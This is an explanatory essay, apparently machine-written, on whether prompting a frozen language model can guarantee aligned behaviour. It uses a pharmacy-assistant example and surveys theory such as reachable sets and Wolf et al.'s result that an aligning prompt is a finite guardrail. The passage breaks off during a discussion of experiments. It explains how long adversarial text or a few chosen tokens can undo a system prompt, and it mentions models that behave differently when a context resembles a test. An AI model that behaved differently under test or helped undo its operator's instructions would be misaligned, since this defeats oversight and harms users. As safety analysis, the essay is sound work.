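# Guarantees for aligning language models by prompting alone

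## What is prompt-based alignment, and what would count as a guarantee?

Prompt-based alignment is steering a language model towards an objective using only text in its context, without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. The text may be instructions, principles, worked examples or a mixture. An objective is a property the outputs should have, together with the rule or judge that decides whether a given output has it. The approach needs no training run and works on models whose owners don't release the weights. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives both as reasons for its appeal.

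Suppose a pharmacy puts a customer assistant on its website. Every conversation starts with an instruction, hidden from the customer, never to recommend a dose of any medicine and to send questions about doses to the pharmacist. In trials, the assistant follows this instruction. What the pharmacy can then promise its customers or a regulator depends on how the model produces its answers and on what kind of promise the pharmacy wants to make.

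### From context to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text in its context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

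Write z for the context and x for a complete answer made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) · p(x₂ | z, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | z, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model with a given context therefore defines a probability distribution over answers. The probabilities of the answers that recommend a dose add up to the failure probability for that context, f(z), which any guarantee about the pharmacy's assistant must limit. A customer who asks the same question twice may get one answer that fails and one that does not. Settings outside the prompt also change f(z). Operators commonly divide the scores by a "temperature" before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

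The weights determine the function and the context is its input, so changing the context changes the output without changing the weights. In a transformer, the usual architecture, the context affects the output through attention, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. For each position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into shares, and adds the values, in those shares, to the representation it uses to compute the next scores. The tokens of "never recommend a dose" therefore enter the calculation of every later token. How much they contribute depends on the comparison, and therefore on what the customer has written since.

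Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, express the same effect as an edit to the weights. Let a be the output of an attention layer at some token when the instruction is absent, d the shift that the instruction causes, and M the matrix by which the next layer multiplies what it receives. With the instruction present, the result is M(a + d). One gets exactly the same result without the instruction by replacing M with

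M + (M d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because the added term, applied to a, yields M d. Nobody carries this edit out; it is a mathematical equivalent of what the network computes anyway. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to more realistic transformer blocks. For anyone hoping for guarantees, the awkward part is that a and d belong to the token at hand. An instruction does not turn the model into one amended model that an engineer could inspect once and for all. It corresponds to a different small edit at each token of each conversation. Dherin and colleagues do approximate these edits by a single static one in order to compress prompts, but the exact identity holds only token by token.

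In a second account, which works at the level of behaviour, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025) treat a prompt's text as evidence about which of the concepts learned in pretraining applies. In their formula, the log odds of a concept after the prompt equal its log odds before, plus the log of the ratio between the text's probability under that concept and its probability otherwise. If a persona starts at odds of 1 to 99, text that is 99 times likelier under that persona brings it to even odds. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers fitted a persona, then measured how often it answered new questions in character. That probability rose in an S-shaped curve, slowly and then abruptly, and the fitted formula's predictions correlated with held-out measurements at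 0.98. Near the steep part of the curve, a little more text can change the behaviour sharply. The evidence comes mostly from yes-or-no questions put to models of seven to nine billion parameters, and even a very good fit does not limit how often a model can fail.

### The forms it takes

The most common form of prompt-based alignment is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words, on topics from bullet points to weapons. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank text that the model fetches with its tools. Developers train the model to follow this ranking, but the architecture doesn't enforce it, because the system prompt and the user's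 messages reach the network as one string.

A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, which is convenient but makes it hard to promise anything about the prompt. Neumann and colleagues trace the edits that xAI made to the prompt of its chatbot Grok in July 2025, when Grok produced hate speech and the company blamed unauthorised changes to the prompt. On 9 July xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar line, and on 15 July it added an instruction not to adopt the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or the company. Grok's behaviour that week depended on which version of the prompt was in use.

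Worked examples are another form of prompt-based alignment. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tested whether examples alone could make a model with no training in following instructions act as a chat assistant. Han used the base version of Meta's Llama 2, which had only been pretrained to continue text, and a store of 9,716 requests, each paired with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. For each new request, a retrieval program found the most similar requests in the store, about nine on average, and Han placed them with their answers before the new request, with the closest match last. He tested the method on 300 requests that were not in the store and drew five answers to each. GPT-4 served as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, and compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

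Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter model won 11.4% of the comparisons. It won 62.9% with randomly chosen examples and 78.4% with retrieved ones. Meta's fine-tuned chat version of the same size won 84.1%. By this judge's measure, prompting alone achieved most of the improvement that fine-tuning did, though the prompt included answers from a model that had already been through alignment training.

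In the same paper, Han asked the model to insult the user with swear words and sampled four answers. He printed two of them, a polite refusal and an insult, both from the same weights. Of the five closest examples in the store, two showed refusals and three showed ordinary compliance, and Han conjectured that this mixture caused the inconsistency. A pharmacy would care more about this inconsistency than about the win rate, which is averaged over 1,500 answers and doesn't show it.

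A developer can use an optimiser to choose the prompt instead of writing it by hand. Programs such as DSPy try different sets of examples and keep the set that scores best on a development set, a batch of inputs reserved for such choices. The result is still only a text prompt for a model whose weights stay fixed. Because the prompt was selected for its score on the development set, that score overstates how well it works, and the developer needs fresh examples to judge it.

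In a hybrid approach, developers first train a model to take its objective from the prompt and then vary the prompt at will. For example, CoSA, which Pan and colleagues include in their survey, lets a deployer describe in a "safety config" what the model may and may not produce. The weights stay frozen during use, but the outcome depends on the earlier training as well as the prompt.

Prompt-based alignment excludes filters that screen finished answers and methods that alter token scores during generation, although Pan and colleagues cover them in the same survey. The pharmacy may well want a filter, but a guarantee about the model and filter together would apply to a different system from the prompted model alone.

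### The parts of a guarantee

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write that the methodology of language models "comes with limited guarantees". A guarantee can be divided into four parts: the property promised, the inputs covered, the probability that the property holds, and the assumptions behind the claim. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language-model systems, gives an example: the probability of a safe response to a prompt from a stated distribution of harm-eliciting prompts is at least 0.99. Testers check such a claim on prompts drawn independently from that distribution and attach a confidence level to the result.

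The property is harder to define than it sounds. An assistant might repeat the dose printed on the packet, or say that adults "usually" take two tablets and should ask the pharmacist, and it is unclear whether either counts as recommending a dose. Someone has to write a rule for such cases, and a person or a model has to apply it. If an LLM judge does the scoring, the guarantee is about the judge's verdicts, and it applies to whether the assistant actually recommends doses only to the extent that those verdicts are correct.

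Under a worst-case guarantee, the failure probability f(z) stays at or below some limit, possibly zero, for every input z in a stated set. A distributional guarantee limits the average of f(z) over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Suppose customers ask a thousand equally common kinds of question, and the model never gives a dose in response to 990 of them but gives one half the time in response to the other ten. The average failure rate is 10 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.5%, which meets a distributional guarantee of at most 1%, even though a parent who asks one of those ten kinds of question has a 50% chance of being given a dose.

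In a distributional guarantee, the failure rate depends partly on chance, both in which messages arrive and in which answers the software samples. The risk level, α, is the highest failure rate the guarantee tolerates. Even when everybody has worked properly, a certificate can be wrong because the testers happened to draw an unrepresentative sample of messages. The chance of that is the failure level, δ. Sampling error is removed when the model's output distribution can be worked out directly. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that computes sound bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt has some property. Each bound covers only one prompt, so the next customer's message needs its own.

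A purely empirical claim describes only what happened in a test. To become a guarantee about future conversations, it needs an argument that the test results also apply to them.

The pharmacy could make any of three promises, each stronger than the one above it.

| The pharmacy's promise | Kind | Inputs covered | Probability | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In our trial of 400 questions, no answer recommended a dose | Empirical | Those 400 questions, one answer to each | None stated | The scoring was right |
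| At most 1 answer in 100 to new customer questions will recommend a dose | Distributional | New questions from the same source as the test questions | α = 0.01, δ = 0.05 | Right scoring; an independent sample; the same model, prompt, settings and mix of customers |
| No message will ever draw out a dose | Worst-case | Every message that fits into the context | Failure probability zero | Right scoring; the same model, prompt and settings |

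Customers will think the pharmacy has made the last promise even when it has made only the first. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls worst-case guarantees strong but hard to obtain for large systems. It considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible but warns that they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice.

Assumptions are also the part of a guarantee that can become outdated. If the pharmacy starts to sell children's medicines, its customers will ask different questions, and the test will no longer match the use. This is called distribution shift. Barez and colleagues point out that guarantees weaken when a developer updates the weights after the evaluation, because the results describe a model that is no longer running. An edit to the system prompt has the same effect and happens more often. Barez and colleagues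 also note that some models behave differently when the context resembles a test. For those models, test questions misrepresent real conversations even if the wording matches.

### Held-out inputs and held-out objectives

Researchers call data "held out" when they set it aside while developing a method so that they can test the method on it. In work on prompts, the phrase covers two different situations.

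Held-out inputs are new requests scored on an objective that somebody has already tested. Han's 300 test requests were new, but the standard was still the one he had set out to meet, a better answer in GPT-4's judgement. The pharmacy also keeps its objective when it goes from 400 trial questions to next month's customers. Sampling theory is designed for this kind of move, from tested inputs to new ones under the same objective.

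A held-out objective is one that wasn't used to train the method or choose the prompt, though the prompt may now state it for the first time. Suppose the pharmacy has tested its assistant only on doses for years, then adds a sentence to the prompt forbidding it to rank competing brands. The model has the instruction in its context, but the pharmacy has no evidence that its way of writing prompts works for brands as it did for doses.

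Or the prompt may never mention the objective. Nobody at the pharmacy thought to write that the assistant must not tell people to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Whether the assistant does so depends on its training and on how the instruction about doses happens to affect this behavior. The old transcripts may contain the answer, and a pharmacist can score them for this too, but from then on it is a tested objective like the first. Although the pharmacy can draw a random sample of its customers' questions, it can't sample the properties it might one day care about, because it has no comparable list of them.

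## How far can a prompt move a model whose weights are fixed?

Someone writing a prompt for a frozen model can choose only the context. For a given customer question, each system prompt the pharmacy might use yields a distribution over answers, and the set of these distributions is fixed. Writing a better prompt means choosing a better distribution from that set. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can add distributions that no prompt could have produced with the original weights.

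*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows the limit with a network pretrained to predict flips of coins whose bias was random. The prompt is a run of flips. If the next coin lands heads 80% of the time, a long run with 80% heads prepares the network well. But if the next coin's bias is either 20% or 80%, no run of flips prepares it properly, because any run is evidence for one bias and the values near it. Soft prompts, which are lists of numbers tuned by an optimiser and fed in place of tokens, improved the predictions but had the same limit, while fine-tuning the weights gave more flexibility.

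### A trained prompter in front of a frozen model

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, put a bound on what a developer loses by optimising prompts instead of weights. Their system has two language models. A small one, the prompter, rewrites each request q as a new request q′, and a larger frozen one answers q′. If ρ(q′ | q) is the probability that the prompter picks a given rewrite, the probability of answer x is

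p_ρ(x | q) = Σ ρ(q′ | q) · p(x | q′), summed over all rewrites q′

This is a weighted average of distributions that the frozen model already had. Its expected reward can't exceed that of the single best rewrite.

The standard of comparison is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights to raise a learned reward r(q, x). The training objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The ideal result has a known form, in which Z*(q) makes the probabilities add up to one:

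p*(x | q) = p(x | q) · exp(r(q, x) / β) / Z*(q)

Suppose one answer has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. If the frozen model gives the rewarded answer once in a million times, ideal fine-tuning multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises its probability to roughly 2%. A prompter can raise that probability only by rewriting the prompt, and there may be no rewrite that makes the frozen model give the answer more often.

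Trivedi and colleagues train the prompter to maximise

E[r(q, x)] − λ · KL(ρ(· | q) ‖ ρ₀(· | q))

where ρ₀ is the prompter before this training and λ sets the price of departing from it. Let R(q, q′) be the average reward of the frozen model's answers to q′, scored as answers to the original q. The optimal prompter is then

ρ*(q′ | q) = ρ₀(q′ | q) · exp(R(q, q′) / λ) / Z(q)

For example, suppose a prompter chooses between two rewrites of a question, one with an average reward of 0.9 and the other 0.5. Before training, it uses the better rewrite 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. At λ = 0.2, the optimal prompter uses the better rewrite 65% of the time, and its average reward is 0.76. At λ = 0.05, it uses the better rewrite 99.9% of the time, and its average reward is almost 0.9. If ideal fine-tuning would achieve 0.97, the prompter falls at least 0.07 short at any value of λ.

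The theorem bounds this gap in general. Write J for the average reward over all requests and r_max for the largest possible reward. Then

J(p*) − J(p_ρ*) ≤ r_max · A + r_max · B − λ · K

- A is the average distance between the ideal fine-tuned model's answers and the frozen model's answers to the same, unaltered request. The distance is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of answers.
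- B is the average distance, measured in the same way, between the frozen model's answers to the original request and its answers to the untrained prompter's rewrites.
- K is the average KL divergence of the optimal prompter from the untrained one.

A depends only on the frozen model, the reward and β, so no prompter can change it. A is large when the frozen model rarely gives the answers that fine-tuning would favour. B is zero if the untrained prompter leaves requests unchanged, and it grows as the prompter's rewrites change the frozen model's answers more.

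The term λK tightens the bound to account for optimising the prompter. In the worked case, it falls from 0.095 at λ = 0.2 to 0.080 at λ = 0.05 and 0.016 at λ = 0.01, even though the reward rises. The bound therefore becomes looser as the prompter gets better. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a departure K of (A + B)/λ from the untrained prompter can be enough to perform about as well as RLHF. But a developer can't set K independently of λ, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that K ever gets that large.

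The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the gap, so a large right-hand side doesn't mean the gap is large. Trivedi and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work. The gap stays large when even the best rewrite earns far less reward than fine-tuning would. It can be negative because p* maximises reward minus a penalty, while J counts only reward.

In the experiments, the prompters were Phi-3.5-Instruct and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5. The results table lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the frozen models, though the text gives Llama for both. In each setting, GPT-4 compared 100 answers with the same frozen model's answers to the original requests, which came from three public data sets. The table's cells show the prompter's wins and losses.

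| Prompter and frozen model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B | 60–24 | 46–37 | 63–26 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B | 65–23 | 67–23 | 63–30 |
| Phi-3.5, Qwen-2.5-7B | 59–27 | 58–27 | 46–46 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qwen-2.5-7B | 56–30 | 59–25 | 59–27 |

The average is about 58 wins to 29 losses. One setting is a tie, and chance alone could easily produce a split of 46 to 37. One printed example shows where the gains come from. When asked how to reuse plastic bottles, the frozen model described industrial recycling. After the prompter rewrote the question, the model suggested planters and birdhouses, and GPT-4's score rose from 6.5 to 7.5.

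These win rates measure the improvement over using no prompter, whereas the theorem is about the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. For that gap, Trivedi and colleagues provide only charts of mean reward, which they describe as showing the prompted systems getting close to the RLHF-trained model. They report no head-to-head comparison between the two.

Real fine-tuning may also fall short of the ideal p*. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* that models with rewritten prompts could outperform the same models fine-tuned with PPO or DPO, two common training methods, and that combining rewriting with fine-tuning improved results further. A developer who finds that prompting beats a particular fine-tuned model therefore learns something useful about that training run, but little about the theoretical gap.

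### Which outputs a prompt can reach

In control theory, engineers study which states they can drive a machine into with the signals available to them. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the prompt as such a signal. Fix a piece of text c and put a prompt u of at most k tokens before it. An output x belongs to the reachable set R_k(c) if some such u makes the model produce x straight after c. To take chance out of the definition, they have the software always pick the most probable token. For pairs (c, x) drawn from a data set, a model is k-ε controllable if

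Pr[x ∉ R_k(c)] ≤ ε

Their main theorem gives a condition under which a target is out of reach for a single attention layer. Run the layer on c alone, take its output at position i, and let hᵢ be the length of the part that is perpendicular to the target. The prompt has to cancel that part, and each of its tokens can contribute only a limited amount, γᵢ. No prompt of k tokens can reach the target if, at any position,

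hᵢ > k · γᵢ, where γᵢ = (σ_V · M_u / gᵢ) · exp(σ_Q · σ_K · M_u · M_c / √D)

Here σ_V, σ_Q and σ_K are the largest factors by which the layer's value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector. M_u and M_c are the lengths of the longest token vectors in the prompt and in c, D is the number of entries in a key, and gᵢ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores from position i to the tokens of c. If hᵢ is 0.5 and γᵢ is 0.02, every prompt shorter than 25 tokens fails. A longer prompt may or may not work, because the condition can only rule targets out. The condition also applies to only one layer, while a language model stacks dozens of them with other computations in between.

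To test whole models, Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b or Llama-7b produce a chosen next token. When the target was the token that came next in the original text, they found a prompt in over 97% of cases. When the targets were the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, tested on 25 passages, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46.43%. The search may have missed prompts that work, so these figures are lower bounds on how often such a prompt exists.

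Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the lowest-ranked tokens the most likely. Among the targets the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the prompt length needed. An output's low probability in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce it, and whether a prompt can rule out a behaviour needs a separate argument.

Bhargava and colleagues searched for a new prompt for every passage and target, and they controlled only one token, so their 97% result does not show that prompts give near-complete control. The pharmacy needs one prompt that works in front of every question, through answers hundreds of tokens long. *GenCtrl* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a model is controllable on a set of outputs only if every starting point can lead to every output in the set. It derives statistical bounds for estimating reachable and controllable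 sets from samples, and finds that current language and image models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks.

### Universal prompts and ordinary models

Theorems about what prompts can express seem to contradict each other. The argument that prompts are limited starts from the softmax inside attention. Suppose that, in one layer, a word in the customer's question divides its attention 60 to 40 between two other words. If a prompt then takes half of the attention, the shares become 30 and 20, still in a ratio of 3 to 2, because softmax divides every share by the same larger sum. Within that layer, the prompt can add its own contribution and dilute the rest, but it can't change the proportions in which the question's words attend to one another. Petrov, Torr and Bibi developed this observation into a theory that prompts can elicit skills the model already has but may fail on tasks that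 need new attention patterns.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for a single-layer transformer with fixed weights. It constructs a data set of two examples that share a token, and shows that the transformer cannot memorise this data set through a tuned prompt. More adjustable numbers in the prompt don't remove this limit, which the paper treats as an essential disadvantage compared with fine-tuning.

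By contrast, *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several proofs of universality. In one, Petrov and colleagues (2024) show that a transformer with the right prompt can approximate any function in a broad class. Another shows that prompts can make a transformer emulate any computable function.

The two groups of results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the weights. The universality proofs assume a transformer with specially designed weights, for example an interpreter that runs the prompt as a program. Several also allow soft prompts, which users can't type as text. Depth also matters because, from the second layer on, the representations of the question already contain the prompt's contribution, so the proportions of attention can change.

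Yu and colleagues prove their own universality result, which shows how much such a proof can assume. For almost any list of N questions, they construct a transformer that will give any chosen set of answers, up to a fixed length, when given the right prompt. The result allows the prompt to grow with both N and the length of the answers, so it can be long enough to spell out the answers. The result fails if the answers can be any length, because for some lists of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers from text prompts whose length is at most a fixed power of the answers' length.

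Part of the difficulty is that there are far more possible answers than short prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts and about 10⁴⁸¹ hundred-token answers. If the software always picks the most likely token, each prompt yields one answer to a given question, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of these answers. This matters less for alignment than for exact recall, because many different answers satisfy the pharmacy's rule about doses and the prompt only has to produce one of them.

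Yu and colleagues also prove two theorems about prompt length. The prompt's effect on the average token approaches zero as the answer gets longer relative to the prompt. If the prompt is long enough relative to the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's. The theorems establish that such lengths exist for every transformer, but not that they occur in practice; Claude, for example, can still tell short questions apart despite its long system prompt.

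### Prompting against activation steering

The size of the reachable set is weak evidence of how well an ordinary, sensibly written prompt works. Comparisons with activation steering, which also leaves the weights unchanged, are better evidence. In activation steering, an engineer finds a direction in the network's internal activations that is associated with some behaviour, such as expressing fear, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. This requires access to the network's internals and can produce internal states unlike those that arise from text.

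Prompting has done well in comparisons with steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested both on personality, sentiment and language features, at three levels of detail. Prompting did better overall, and its combined score stayed at about 3.0 at every level. Steering could match or beat it at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the two finer ones. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. On personas based on public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1.

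Newer steering methods compete better with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains the intervention to imitate how a prompt changes the activations at each token. The resulting method compares favourably with prompting on personas and on AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into a fluent, relevant answer. Prompting stays ahead on IFEval, which tests more complex instructions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a method that beats the best earlier steering on AxBench by 48 to 70% but still loses to prompting there. The same method beats prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion on all three models tested.

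Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, found that steering a random fraction of the tokens outperformed a carefully written instruction in five of six settings. The settings covered reducing toxicity and expressing fear or sadness on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B, and automatic classifiers judged the results. Both models are small, and steering was compared with only one instruction per task. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) summarises the wider literature more favourably to prompting, describing it as still a strong baseline that can offer the better trade-off between control and text quality.

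Steering seems to work best for broad dispositions such as mood, and prompting for objectives that involve knowledge or several conditions. The pharmacy's instruction, "Never give a dose, and send such questions to the pharmacist", is closer to the objectives that suit prompting, so a prompt is a reasonable choice there. But like Han's win rates, all these scores are averages that can hide failures on particular questions.

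### From existence to a prompt in hand

Even if some prompt would make the pharmacy's model answer every question on a list correctly, the pharmacy would still have to find it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Finding the best prompt is at least as hard as deciding whether a suitable one exists.

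The proof constructs transformers that encode logic puzzles, so that a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Nobody trains models to encode such puzzles, and typical cases may be much easier. The searches by Bhargava and colleagues usually succeeded, although there were 10⁴⁸ candidate prompts, too many to try them all. Because of the hardness result, developers have no general assurance that a search will succeed. When a search fails, they can't tell whether no suitable prompt exists or the optimiser missed it. The same doubt applies to the cases where steering beat prompting, because a better instruction might have reversed the result.

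The best prompt also depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose prompt A always gives an acceptable answer to 60% of questions and never to the rest, while prompt B has a 50% chance of answering each question acceptably. With one answer per question, A does better, at 60% against 50%. If the software draws four answers and a reliable judge picks the best, A stays at 60% and B rises to 94%. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, therefore choose the prompt and the number of answers together. They prove a bound on their algorithm's probability of error for a limited training budget and test the algorithm on six tasks. Such a bound helps a developer choose well among the candidate prompts, but a better prompt may lie outside them. When a judge picks the answer, the result covers the model and the judge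 together, as it does with a filter.

A good prompt is easy to recognise only in the setting of the NP-completeness proof, which has a finite list of questions with known right answers. Align-Pro judges answers with a learned reward model, so an optimal prompter is optimal by that model's scores. The pharmacy has no complete list of questions, since its customers will write ones that nobody has tried. The measurements of reach also apply to customers' text. If four well-chosen tokens can make one of the least likely outputs the most likely, those tokens may come from a customer as easily as from the pharmacy.

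## Can a prompt rule a behaviour out?

If the software samples from the softmax, no prompt can make an answer's probability exactly zero, because every token keeps a positive probability however low its score is. An instruction that pushes one token's score 13.8 below its rival's makes the odds about a million to one against it, but the token can still be sampled. Software that always picks the most probable token excludes unlikely answers to a given message, though a different message may change which token is most probable.

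The pharmacy might accept a small risk instead of none, as long as the chance of a dose in the reply stays below one in a million whatever a customer writes. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a certain class of models, an aligning prompt can't guarantee this either if customers can write as much as they like. How far the result applies to real models depends on the assumptions that define the class.

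### Two components in one model

The framework, which Wolf and colleagues call Behavior Expectation Bounds, starts with a score B(s) between −1 and +1 for every sentence s. The pharmacy could give −1 to a sentence that recommends a dose and +1 to any other. The behaviour of a model P after a context z is the expected score of its next sentence:

B_P(z) = Σ p(s | z) · B(s), summed over all sentences s

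With the pharmacy's scoring, the expected score is 1 − 2f(z), where f(z) is the chance that the next sentence recommends a dose. An expected score of −0.9 means a 95% chance of failure. The score covers only one sentence, so detecting a reply that starts well and goes wrong later requires scoring a larger unit, such as the paragraph.

The central assumption is that the model's distribution over whole texts is a weighted sum of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

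P(text) = w · P₋(text) + (1 − w) · P₊(text)

It is as if someone had chosen between two authors by lot before the first word, with probability w for the bad one, and the chosen author then wrote everything. (The original paper writes the weight as α.) A well-aligned model has a tiny w. Three more quantities describe the components:

- γ is a negative number that limits how well P₋ can behave. After every possible context, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ.
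- β measures how distinguishable the components are. After any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the next one favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.
- σ measures how similar the components are. Over n sentences, the variance of the total evidence is less than nσ², so the evidence in a particular text can't stray too far from the average.

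Theorem 3.1 needs only the mixture, γ and β. For any ε above zero, it shows that some context brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, and that this context needs no more than

(1/β) · (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Because w enters through its logarithm, making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences.

The proof uses the same log-odds rule as Bigelow and colleagues, with the two components in place of concepts. Given a context, the model is again a mixture of P₋ and P₊, with new weights:

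log odds of P₋ after the text = log(w / (1 − w)) + log(P₋(text) / P₊(text))

The last term is a sum with one entry per sentence. For k sentences drawn from P₋, that sum averages more than kβ, so at least one text of k sentences must reach the average. With that text in the context, the log odds rise by at least β per sentence. As they rise, the distribution of the model's next sentence approaches P₋, whose score never exceeds γ. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues use the similarity condition to show that most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ have this effect.

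### What an aligning prompt adds

Theorem 3.2 puts a system prompt of m sentences in front of the conversation. The length that is enough to undo the alignment then grows by

(β′/β) · m + (σ/β) · √(m/δ) + 1

sentences. Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence for P₊ in each sentence drawn from P₊, and δ is the chance that the result fails for a particular aligning prompt. The theorem also requires that P₋ remain distinguishable after any prefix that ends in an ill-behaved sentence, and that P₋ always give such sentences more probability than P₊ does.

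The aligning prompt therefore helps by a finite amount, roughly proportional to its length, and Wolf and colleagues call it a finite guardrail. Their theorem treats the prompt as a random sample from P₊, whereas the pharmacy writes its instruction on purpose, and a well-chosen sentence may carry far more evidence than an average one. Summing the log odds gives much the same answer in that case. If the instruction favours P₊ by A nats, the opposing text needs about A/β more sentences. Only an instruction that has exactly zero probability under P₋ would remove P₋ permanently.

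Suppose w is 0.001 and every opposing sentence adds 0.5 nats to the log odds. The log odds start at −6.9 and reach zero, which is even odds, after 6.9/0.5 = 13.8 sentences, rounded up to 14. An aligning prompt that subtracts 10 nats lowers the start to −16.9 and raises the number of sentences to 34. The table gives the weight of the ill-behaved component as opposing sentences are added.

| Opposing sentences | Without the aligning prompt | With it |
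|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.000005% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.0007% |
| 14 | 52% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 96% | 0.1% |
| 34 | over 99.99% | 52% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 96% |

The aligning prompt makes the ill-behaved component about 22,000 times rarer in ordinary use, so it would look very successful in any test of typical questions. But a customer who keeps writing can still bring out the bad behaviour, with 20 more sentences than it would take without the prompt.

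The weight equals the failure probability only if P₋ always fails and P₊ never does. The example also assumes that every sentence adds the same evidence, whoever wrote it and however much came before. Bigelow and colleagues found that each further example in a context adds less evidence than the one before. Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where the evidence per sentence can shrink towards zero as long as the total still grows without limit. If the total were 0.5 nats times the square root of the number of sentences, reaching even odds would take 191 sentences without the aligning prompt and 1,144 with it, so the guardrail would be much longer but still finite.

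Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of messages may work in theory as a safeguard, but the theorems don't guarantee it. In the example, a customer limited to 20 sentences could add 10 nats, exactly what the aligning prompt took away, and the weight would never exceed 0.1%. That calculation requires a maximum for the evidence that any single sentence can carry, whereas β is only a lower bound on an average. The lengths given in both theorems are sufficient, but shorter texts may also be enough. The theorems therefore limit how much protection an aligning prompt can give, without establishing a minimum.

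In a conversation, the model's own replies join the context. Theorem 3.3 shows that a customer then needs more text in total than in a single message, because well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊. If each reply in the example had four sentences worth 0.5 nats each, a customer would have to write more than four opposing sentences per turn to make any progress. An operator could strengthen the effect by repeating the instruction after every message, so that the aligning text grows with the conversation. This would help less if each repetition adds less evidence than the last, as the findings of Bigelow and colleagues suggest it might.

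### The experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues first posted their paper in April 2023 and ran their experiments on Meta's Llama 2 models, released that year. Since nobody can extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, they used substitutes. For P₋, they fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model on statements that displayed an unwanted behaviour. For P₊, they used the unaltered chat model.

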